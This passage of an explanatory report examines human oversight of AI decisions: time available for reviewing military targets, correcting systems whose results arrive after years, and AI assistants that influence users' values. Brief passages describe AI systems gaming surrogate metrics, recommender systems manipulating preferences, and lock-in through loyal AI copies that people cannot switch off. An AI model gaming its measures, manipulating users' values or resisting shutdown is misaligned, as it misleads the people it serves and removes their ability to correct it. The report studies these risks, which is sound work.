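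Nobody has published the number of people who reviewed targets, so the table uses invented numbers of reviewers to illustrate the possible range. It assumes 1,000 targets spread evenly over 24 hours, and reviewers who do nothing else and take no breaks.

| Reviewers on duty at all times | Time per target with one reviewer | Time per target with two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
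| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 72 minutes |

If a proper check took two hours, as it might when an analyst has to find and compare recent images, the military would need about 83 reviewers on duty at all times, or 250 people in three eight-hour shifts. The real situation could be better, because planners may have vetted many targets before the war began. It could also be worse if targets arrived in bursts or if reviewers became less careful after approving hundreds of sound ones. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review.

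The Patriot crew had one minute to decide because they believed a missile was about to hit them. The school was a fixed building, and checking it for another day would have risked much less than waiting to fire at a missile. Surprise may be a good reason to strike many targets at once, but commanders can finish checking the list before they start, and where they did not, their own schedule caused the shortage of time.

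*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian deaths. Some people had expected AI to do so by giving commanders better information. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, but the military could have changed its tactics or pace of attack at the same time, so the rise alone doesn't show that Maven was the cause.

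### Does competition push people out of the decision?

Suppose two armies have equally good weapons, but one waits ten seconds for a person to approve each shot. If ten seconds decide who survives, the slower army has a strong reason to drop the approval. Its rival then has less time to respond and a stronger reason to drop any human approval it still requires. Both may end up with less control than they wanted and no lasting advantage. Common Dreams reports that analysts worry countries such as the United States may remove people from the process because people slow it down and small advantages can decide a battle.

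This argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where a person who takes too long may be killed before deciding. It is weaker for planned attacks on buildings. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), the analyst Noah Sylvia described growing pressure on commanders to produce targets faster, but this pressure can come from their own superiors as much as from the enemy. Speed also harms a military when it leads to mistakes, as it did when Patriot systems shot down allied aircraft.

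The war on Iran gives some reason to doubt that faster targeting wins wars. By July the US commander in the region had reportedly warned that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still striking American forces in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The first day's pace may still have saved American or Israeli lives by destroying weapons before Iran could use them. Nobody has shown how the war would have gone with slower targeting.

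### Can rules keep people in control?

People can limit where, when and against what a weapon may act, and they can set these limits days in advance, when they have time to think. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board called for safe corridors in which aircraft could return to base, and the British inquiry called for narrowing the missile criteria to the threat from Iraq. An enemy may exploit such limits by flying down the corridor or using a missile outside the criteria. For planned strikes, software could block any target whose latest image is older than a set age until an analyst has checked it again. The rule would have to apply to every target, because a reviewer cannot easily guess which records are out of date.

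The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves officials to decide what level is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the directive exempts certain human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The military is already testing fully autonomous weapons, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

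National rules do little to reassure a rival, so some people want countries to agree that humans must keep control of certain decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese governments both recorded this in writing. The statement was not a treaty and included no way to check compliance.

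The results of the 2026 talks are less clear. In September the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Until one does, the claim depends on Bessent's account, and nobody outside the talks can tell whether "involved" means approving each strike or only setting the rules beforehand.

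Governments would also struggle to verify such a promise. An inspector can count missiles, but once the inspector left, an army could switch a weapon from semi-automatic to automatic mode in seconds. An agreement about nuclear launches is more likely to last without inspections, because a country whose submarines can survive a first strike gains little from letting a machine retaliate within minutes.

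Countries can also give people more time to decide by changing which weapons they deploy. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors check that they had done so. Soviet officers still faced missiles from submarines and from the United States, but the treaty removed one of the threats that left them least time to think. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

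## How can a system be corrected when its results take years to appear?

People who oversee a system that makes one decision a year have plenty of time to think but very little evidence. Suppose a city uses such a system for planning and learns whether each decision was right only after ten years. After about thirty years, the city knows the results of twenty decisions and is still waiting for the results of ten more.

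Suppose also that the city can accept a failure rate of 10 per cent but not 30 per cent, and treats five or more failures in 20 as an alarm. A system that fails 10 per cent of the time has a 4 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, and one that fails 30 per cent of the time has a 76 per cent chance. Even after three decades, the city therefore has about one chance in four of missing a system with the unacceptable failure rate. On average, three of that system's pending decisions would also fail, and some of those may already be too costly to undo.

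| Alarm rule | Years before the city can apply it | Alarm if 10% of decisions fail | Alarm if 30% of decisions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more failures in 20 | 30 | 13% | 89% |
| 5 or more failures in 20 | 30 | 4% | 76% |
| 8 or more failures in 40 | 50 | 4% | 94% |

With 20 results, the city can catch more bad systems only by raising more false alarms. Another 20 results would solve most of this problem, but they would take another 20 years. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second, with immediate results, produces 20 results in a fiftieth of a second.

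Twenty cities that used the same planner could pool their results and have the first 20 after about ten years. But the figures in the table assume failures are independent. If the planner underestimated sea-level rise, it could fail in all twenty cities at once, and the pooled results would provide little more evidence than a single result. The figures also assume the system stays the same. If the city replaced its software every few years, the newest results in year 30 would come from a version installed by year 20, so an alarm might concern a system the city no longer used.

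### Which decision caused the result?

Even when a result arrives, people may not know which decision caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described the difficulty of dividing credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. A long delay makes this harder because more happens in the meantime. If a district stays dry in 2060, the cause could be a wall from 2040, pumps from 2050 or a run of mild winters.

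AI agents face the same problem on a scale of minutes or hours. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reviews 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. An agent may take more than 100 turns before its training program can check whether it completed the task. Simple training methods give every step the same credit or blame, so when the task fails, a wrong command on the third turn receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

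The most reliable way to measure an action's effect is to return to the moment before it, try something else and compare the results. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect, provided that both attempts start from the same state and continue under the same rules. An engineer can come close to this with a coding agent by restoring its files and the model's internal state, but nobody can restore a city to the way it was years earlier.

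Without that comparison, a complete record of actions and results may not show whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang demonstrates this with a small mathematical example that also applies to flood defences. Suppose a planner chose walls at half the sites and pumps at the other half because of soil conditions that nobody recorded, and every site stayed dry. Perhaps walls would have worked at every site and pumps only where they were installed, or perhaps pumps would have worked at every site and walls only where they were built. The records would be identical in both cases, so a program that learned from them could not determine which defence was better.

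Recording the soil conditions would help only if the planner had sometimes built walls and sometimes pumps on similar soil. If it always made the same choice on a given type of soil, there would be no evidence of how the alternative would have performed there.

### How much does a distant result count?

A reinforcement learning program tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards. In many such programs, each reward counts for less the later it comes:

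total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004 per cent. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes this as an effective horizon, and the program neglects rewards far beyond it.

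How long that horizon lasts in real time depends on how often the system acts. For a planner that decides once a year, 100 steps is a century. A program that adjusts flood gates every hour takes 1,000 steps in about six weeks, so with a 1,000-step horizon it would ignore wear that breaks a gate next winter. Making a system act more often without changing its discount factor therefore makes it more short-sighted.

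Discounting future rewards makes sense if they might never arrive. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* notes that this formula is consistent with believing in a known, constant risk. With a factor of 0.99, the program acts as though each step had a 1 per cent chance of being the last, which may suit a game but not a harbour. A designer can raise the factor to about 0.9993, so that a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about half its weight. But *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that some task will always need a longer horizon than the designer chose. Choosing the factor is also partly a value judgement, because it determines how much a flood in 2090 counts relative to a traffic jam in 2030.

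Many language agents avoid this short-sightedness because their developers don't discount later rewards. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), developers who train agents on tasks with checkable results typically set the discount factor to 1 and give a single reward at the end. The final result then counts in full, however many steps come before it. Training still depends on waiting for that result and identifying what caused it.

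### When can an early measurement replace a late result?

People can use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a result that takes years to appear. Doctors might measure a drug's effect on blood pressure after two months instead of counting strokes over ten years. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, report that between 17 and 78 per cent of medical trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

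A famous failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People often have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors associated these beats with sudden death, and several drugs could suppress them. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats would prevent those deaths. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

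After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. Doctors who monitored only the extra heartbeats would have thought the patients were improving. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989.

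The statistician Ross Prentice published a condition for a valid surrogate in the same year. Among people who start out alike and have the same surrogate measurement, knowing who received the treatment must not help to predict the final outcome. In symbols,

Y ⊥ W | S, X

where Y is the final outcome, W is the treatment, S is the surrogate, X is what people were like beforehand, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome by some route that the surrogate does not measure. In CAST, two similar patients with equally few extra beats could have different chances of dying because one was taking the drug.

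A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still fail this test. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes three levels of evidence. The weakest is a plausible biological link, and the next is an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Before CAST, doctors had the two weaker kinds of evidence about extra heartbeats, but not the strongest.

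### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine many early measurements into one prediction of the final outcome. They tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme or to a control group and followed them for nine years, so the long-term effect was known.

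The test had three steps:

1. Athey and colleagues took the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and ignored who had been in the programme. From these they worked out how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted a person's average employment over nine years.
2. They applied the resulting formula to 5,445 people in Riverside, using only the first six quarters of data after the programme began.
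3. They compared the predictions for Riverside's programme group with those for its control group.

The method predicted that the programme would raise average employment by 6.1 percentage points over the nine years, and the measured effect was 6.4. A forecast that simply extended the average effect of the first six quarters would have been 11.7. Riverside had encouraged people to take any job they could find, which produced large early gains that later faded. The method used records from the other places to estimate how much of an early gain usually lasts. It still needed enough early data, and with only one quarter it predicted a gain of just 1.1 points.

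The test was slightly easier than it sounds because the nine-year average includes the six quarters already observed. The prediction for the remaining 30 quarters was still very close, with an average gain of about 5.0 points against a true gain of about 5.3.

The method relies on Prentice's condition and on people in the two sets of records being comparable. Athey and colleagues found no sign that six quarters of data violated Prentice's condition, but the two sets of records failed the comparability test. Over the nine years, the employment rate of people in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than that of people elsewhere with similar backgrounds and early records. The estimate may have been accurate anyway because this gap was about the same in the programme and control groups, and so cancelled out when one group's result was subtracted from the other's.

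Much of the method's precision comes from these assumptions. Without Prentice's condition, the same six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues could test the condition only because they already had the nine-year results. Officials deciding after 18 months would have had to assume it held, or rely on tests from earlier programmes of the same kind. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogates that have matched long-term results.

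Other tests suggest that such a library would be useful but imperfect. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the method to nine long-running trials in development economics and found that its estimates were too low on average. That error is fairly safe when a policy does good, but dangerous if the method also underestimates late harms. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used the method to train a program that chose which customers to target, and checked the program against 18 months of actual revenue. That program did better than one trained directly on early revenue, which did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

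A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term result once an AI system is trained to improve it, because the system may find ways to improve the surrogate without improving the result. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online platforms. Suppose people who use an app on day 7 are more likely to be using it on day 60. A company could then raise day-7 use by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making the app any more worth keeping. Similarly, a flood planner rewarded for few complaints in its first five years might choose cheap pumps that wear out in the tenth.

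### Do small trials predict long-term effects?

A company or city can try a change on a small group, check the early results and expand the trial in stages. This assumes that early effects point in the same direction as late ones, and that what works for a few will work for everyone.

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem, as the largest run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95 per cent of the time. The size of an effect is less stable. When the music service Pandora changed how many advertisements it played, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

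The exceptions matter because they involve quality, which people may take a long time to notice. In two cases at Facebook, a short trial would have favoured the worse choice. In the first, Facebook removed several quality checks, including checks against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In the second, Facebook cut people's notifications to only the relevant ones. They spent less time on the site at first, but more after a year.

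The experts believed that published research exaggerates how common such reversals are, because surprising results attract attention. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop experiments that start badly, so they rarely find out whether an early loss would have become a gain. Most of the comparisons also cover only weeks or months, so they are weak evidence about decisions whose effects take decades to appear. The workshop concluded that nothing can replace well-run long-term experiments, and that even a few are valuable for checking surrogates.

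Staged trials suit decisions that a city can carry out in parts, such as introducing new drainage rules one district at a time. If the city chooses the first districts at random and leaves others unchanged for several years, it can also separate the effect of the rules from that of the weather. Staged trials don't suit a project like a tidal barrier, because building part of it would not show whether the whole would work.

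### Can simulation or old records supply the missing results?

The AI planners for Copenhagen and Manhattan were trained in simulation, where a program can run through decades in moments and restart from the same point many times. This solves the shortage of results and the credit assignment problem, but only inside the simulator. If the simulator underestimates heavy rain, all of its 10,000 runs repeat the error, and extra runs only make the wrong answer more precise. Training can increase the error, because a program that searches for the best plan tends to find plans that the simulator overrates. A city can test the plan in several simulators, but if they all rely on the same rainfall records, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

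Records of real decisions avoid the simulator's errors, but they show only what happened after the choice people made. To judge a different choice, researchers have to find similar cases in which someone made it. Sigerson and colleagues also discuss a 21-month experiment at Pandora, in which researchers compared the true effects of advertising with estimates from ordinary usage records. The estimates were often wrong, and some had the wrong sign, even with several sophisticated methods and plenty of data.

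Language models add another difficulty, because a model may have read how a past decision turned out. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Future-as-Label* by using only events that took place after the model's training data ended. They gave the model news from before each event, asked for a probability, and rewarded it according to what happened days or weeks later. They trained the model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 others from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and what happened, was 27 per cent better than before training. It also beat a model seven times its size.

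This safeguard limits the time span the test can cover. If a model's training data ends in 2025, a fair test of its judgement on decisions whose results take 20 years to appear cannot finish before 2045. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1995 and ask it about the decisions of that year, but the model would have far less text to learn from.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict events that had not yet happened. Every evening an AI agent searched the web and estimated the chances of events due to be settled the next day. The training system saved everything the agent had read and done, looked up the outcomes the following evening, and updated the model. Three models improved over successive days of training. The system aimed for 500 questions a day, and the yearly planner would need 510 years to collect 500 results.

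Both experiments show that AI can learn from results that arrive after a delay, but forecasting is an easier problem than planning. One *FutureWorld* question asked how hot Dallas would be on a certain day. The temperature does not depend on the forecast, so once it is known, researchers can score every forecast the agent might have made. But a city that builds a wall can't observe what would have happened under a different plan.

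### Can experts judge the reasoning instead?

Experts can examine a plan's reasoning before its results appear. AI developers do something similar in process supervision, which *TRACE* (2026) describes as feedback on the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It works best where someone can check each step, as in algebra. Applying it to long-term plans means assuming that reasoning that convinces experts also leads to good results.

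The heart drugs are a warning against that assumption because the case for them was easy to believe. Extra beats can develop into a fatal rhythm, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, philosophers usually treat the episode as proof that trial results deserve more trust than reasoning about causes. The philosopher Bennett Holman disagrees, arguing that drug companies' money had distorted the evidence, so the case cannot settle which deserves more trust. Either way, a city whose experts all learned from the same flawed research will not find the flaw by asking more of them.

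Expert review is more useful for rejecting plans than for confirming them. A reviewer can find an arithmetic mistake, a forgotten district or an outdated sea-level estimate within days, and can correct it without knowing how the plan would turn out. Zhang treats AI judges' scores as stand-ins for an action's real effect unless someone has checked them against what happens when the action changes. Human reviewers' judgments need a similar check, which is hard to arrange when so few results exist.

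A city could get more results to check by asking the planner and its reviewers to predict yearly outcomes of each decision, such as water levels, repair costs or the number of flooded homes. If the city makes one decision a year and collects ten yearly predictions for each, it can check 45 of them by the tenth year, before the final result of any decision is known. Predictions about the same project tend to succeed or fail together, so these checks provide less evidence than checks on 45 separate decisions would. Someone who predicts next year's repair costs well may still be bad at predicting the condition of a wall in forty years. But if the planner is repeatedly wrong about the near future, the city has reason to stop following its advice decades before the first wall fails.

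## What if human values change before a decision has run its course?

A flood wall can keep the water out for sixty years, as its designers promised, and still be wrong for the people who live behind it, who might have preferred to keep their view of the harbour and let one street flood now and then. Late evidence about results doesn't reveal this kind of failure, because it shows only whether a decision achieved its original aim.

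It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Did the system read people's values correctly at the start?
- Have those values changed since?
- Whose values should count: those of the people who decided, those living with the effects, or those not yet born?

Better surveys can correct misreadings of people's values, and repeated surveys can detect changes in them, but surveys can't determine whose answers should count. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, treat this as a question of ethics and collective choice as well as optimisation. In one of their examples, planners, developers, campaigners and residents negotiate a city's land-use plan until it reflects their different values. The residents of 2080 take no part in that negotiation, though some of them may live with the plan for longer than any of the negotiators.

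### How far can opinion move in thirty years?

In 1996, 27 per cent of US adults thought same-sex marriage should be legal. Support reached 71 per cent in 2022 and had fallen to 65 per cent by May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

Suppose a pension fund had installed software in 1996 to decide who counted as a member's spouse, and had fixed the rule to that year's majority view. Left alone, the software would now refuse a survivor's pension to anyone whose late spouse was of the same sex. About two-thirds of adults would disagree with that rule, and it would conflict with the law. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court recognised these marriages nationwide in 2015, and that there were more than 800,000 married same-sex couples by 2025. A court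 would soon correct the pension fund, but a planning system that had fixed a less visible judgement, such as the value of an hour of a commuter's time, might go uncorrected for decades.

Projecting the trend would not have solved the fund's problem. Support rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year from 1996 to 2022. Continuing that rise would have given a forecast of about 78 per cent for 2026, which is 13 points too high. The recent fall in overall support is only slightly larger than chance could produce between two polls of about 1,000 people, but support among Republicans dropped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent.

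A system can misjudge public opinion even with a good survey if it relies on the wrong question. In 2022, 71 per cent of Americans called same-sex relations morally acceptable, and the same share supported legal same-sex marriage. A year later, the first figure had fallen to 64 per cent while the second was unchanged, so software that treated the two answers as interchangeable would have been wrong by seven points.

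The series also compares different groups of people, since anyone who was an adult in 1996 is now at least 48. The figures alone can't show how much of the rise came from people changing their minds and how much came from younger adults replacing older ones. They also don't show whether the majority's view should have decided the matter in 1996, when same-sex couples had far more at stake than anyone else.

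### How could AI assistants slow a change in values?

Three researchers at Google DeepMind modelled what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant that learned their values and also influenced them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe each user with three quantities:

- V is the user's values.
- M is the assistant's estimate of those values.
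- E is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions.

Each is a position in a space with 60 dimensions, of which 40 stand for values that concern the whole society and 20 for those of a smaller community. At every step the assistant moves its estimate some of the way towards the user's values:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

The user's values move too:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(F − V) + a small random change

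F is the average of the user's friends' values. λ (lambda) sets how fast the assistant learns, α (alpha) how strongly it influences the user, w how fast the user learns from experience, and s how much friends matter. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but says that this use of the term is unusual and that α could be seen as a type of AI influence. Its finding that stronger alignment leaves people worse off is therefore about influence, and doesn't mean an assistant should ignore what its user wants.

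Suppose conditions change suddenly. Users start to move towards the new E, but their assistants still hold the old estimate and pull them back. The estimate follows the users, always some way behind. If conditions drift steadily instead, the average user trails them by

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps.

The table uses the paper's default of 0.05 for w. The last column comes from working through the equations for an average user after a single sudden change.

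| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Lag behind a steady drift | Share of a sudden change still to be made after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 20 steps | Under 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0 (never updates) | Grows without limit | 67%, permanently |

An assistant that never updates its estimate of the user's values keeps the user from fully adopting new ones. With α at 0.1, the user moves a third of the way to the new values and stops, because the influence of the old estimate then balances the influence of experience. An influential assistant does much less harm if it learns quickly.

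The researchers simulated 1,000 users and their assistants, usually for 10,000 steps. Stronger influence left users further from E and slowed their recovery from a shock. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme shock, users whose assistants had an α of 0.5 stayed far from the new values and kept using their assistants heavily. The model assumes that people judge an assistant by how well it agrees with them. During a steady drift, the disagreement between user and assistant depends only on λ, so users get no extra warning when their assistant is more influential. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

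Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system always settles after a shock if λ is above zero. The users they describe as trapped in that run were therefore still recovering, very slowly, when it ended 120 steps after the shock. The loss from a steady drift also depends heavily on the settings. By the paper's formulas, a user would lose less than 2 per cent of the best possible score with the default assistant and about 12 per cent with α at 0.5.

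The damage could be greater if institutions follow public opinion, because a public that changes slowly then slows the institutions too. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, society's pace of change is half that of outside events when there is no AI influence, a third with the default assistant, and a seventh with α at 0.5.

These figures describe the equations, not a real population. The experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite as evidence of AI influence mostly tested AI models that pushed people towards a particular view. In one, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average. The experiments didn't measure the effect of an assistant that holds people to their own earlier views. The simulated population also has no births or deaths, so the simulation can't represent change that comes from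 one generation replacing another.

The model's most contestable assumption is that moving toward E is always good. If conditions rewarded people for giving up a belief in human rights, that change would count as successful adaptation in the model, and an assistant that slowed it would look harmful. The researchers acknowledge this. The same problem affects their proposed remedy, an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when its user falls behind E. Such an assistant would have to know which values suit the new conditions, but in practice it could only estimate this from indirect signs.

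### Could AI make values permanent?

Lock-in is a state in which people can no longer, in practice, change values or rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes several ways advanced AI could cause it, most of which rely on enforcement rather than influence.

Religions and political institutions can last for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions without altering them. But people have to interpret these texts, and each generation reads them differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a government could preserve its interpreters too, by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Human soldiers and officials may lose faith in a government, but each new copy would start out as loyal as the original.

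AI could also enforce agreements. Two countries might program their automated armies to obey a treaty, in a way that each could verify, or hand enforcement to a "treaty bot" that neither controls. They could make the agreement last indefinitely, even if both later regretted it, whereas today two governments that regret a treaty can agree to end it. A single country could make an irrevocable threat to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliation would hurt its own people. People might use future technology to make their own beliefs, or their children's, permanent.

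These scenarios are speculative. They require models whose behaviour stays the same in situations nobody foresaw, and machines that people can't switch off or replace. Nobody has shown that either is possible over centuries. Someone would also have to choose to make a decision permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which they compare to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments might therefore have to make such choices quickly. American support for same-sex marriage took more than a decade to grow from 27 per cent to a majority, and a permanent rule adopted in the first year of that shift would have ruled out the changes that followed.

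### What if a system follows people too closely?

A system that adopts every change in what people want avoids lock-in, but it may act on a passing mood. Tzeng and Dignum imagine an employee who values honesty and whose manager tells them to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. An assistant that learned from this one act might conclude that the employee no longer cared about openness.

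Learning more slowly reduces this risk but brings back the lag. In the DeepMind model, an assistant with λ at 0.1 moves a tenth of the way towards what its user currently wants at each step, and trails a steady change by ten steps. With λ at 0.5, it moves half of the way and trails by two steps. The effect of a passing mood also fades faster at the higher setting, so the mood does lasting damage mainly when the system makes an irreversible decision before the effect has faded. A planner could therefore follow recent opinion when it sets next month's bus timetable, but wait several years to see whether a change of opinion lasts before it recommends demolishing a district.

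Waiting gives little protection against sustained manipulation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's choices can reflect addiction, social pressure or advertising as well as their values, and a system that records only the choices can't distinguish between these causes. When people write down their values instead, they often write political slogans, which gives influence to whoever popularised them.

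An AI system can also change people's values and then act on the changed values. Tomašev and colleagues review research on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. Such a program can score better by shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody designed it to. Edelman and colleagues see a similar problem in long conversations with a chatbot, where it becomes hard to separate what the user wanted from what the model suggested and the user accepted.

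Slow systems could do the same without ever talking to anyone. Suppose a planner replaces a city's tram lines with wide roads. Residents buy cars, and twenty years later a survey shows that they care a great deal about roads. The survey is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the planner understood the city.

### Would it help to record people's reasons?

Edelman and colleagues propose that systems record why people hold a value as well as what they prefer. A ranking can show that someone puts honesty above tact, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. A flood planner might record that residents want short journeys because they collect their children from school. If the schools later introduced buses, the planner would have reason to ask them again before the next survey was due.

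Reasons could also help distinguish a change that people would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. One test is whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Another is whether it explains when each of two conflicting values should apply. For example, respect for a listener might explain when to be blunt and when to be tactful.

The paper describes one working method, called Moral Graph Elicitation. In one case, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. A simple vote would have split the participants by their views on abortion. The model asked what they would focus on when choosing their words, such as whether a reply was kind or supportive, and people who disagree about abortion may well agree on that.

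People often find reasons for a view after they have adopted it, and a skilled manipulator supplies reasons too. The recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage shows how hard it can be to tell why people changed their minds. Gallup notes that the fall came as conservative leaders were pushing back against diversity programmes. The leaders' arguments may have convinced some people, while others may have followed their party, and both groups could give an interviewer the same reasons. Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement, and that standard may look dated in fifty years. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

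The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people who expect their values to change should give some weight to their past, present and future values. Tomašev and colleagues note that an assistant that learns only from past behaviour gives no weight to its user's future values. Pettigrew's proposal concerns one person over a lifetime. Extending it to later generations is harder, because the decision may shape what those generations value, and they can't object to how much weight their values are given.

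### How do AI companies revise the values they write down?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that sets out how their models should behave, and use it in training. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Outsiders can comment, and the company has made many changes in response, but it keeps the final decision.

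OpenAI has revised the Spec repeatedly since the first version in 2024 and describes no fixed timetable. It says revisions usually come from public feedback, problems that staff find, changes in company policy, and new products or abilities. A shift in public values could enter through the feedback, but OpenAI doesn't list a regular check for one. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects to achieve within three months. That may suit a chatbot, which the company can retrain, but it is very short for advice about a sea wall.

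OpenAI published the latest revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to work out what people want. Using these records could help a model notice that a user's wishes have changed, or lead it to keep following old ones. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged the new one similar to the old in both philosophy and practice.

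In its current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to revise the text as its understanding improved. The constitution favours judgement over fixed rules because rules "fail to anticipate every situation". Tomašev and colleagues consider relying on judgement more robust to changing circumstances in principle. Edelman and colleagues are more doubtful about any plain-text document, because a model must work out anew in each situation what a word such as "helpful" requires. The word's meaning could then drift even if nobody edits the text.

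Companies can also ask the public to help write a model's principles, as in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which Tomašev and colleagues describe. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social measures and did equally well on standard tests. But Edelman and colleagues note that the process produced principles such as "The AI should be fun", which are hard to apply consistently.

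Even a carefully chosen document could make people's values more alike if it never changed. Tomašev and colleagues added a fixed constitution to their model of two separate communities whose conditions favour opposite values, at +1 and −1. If the constitution is set at zero and pulls on the assistants as strongly as their users do, then under the default settings the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as they would be without it.

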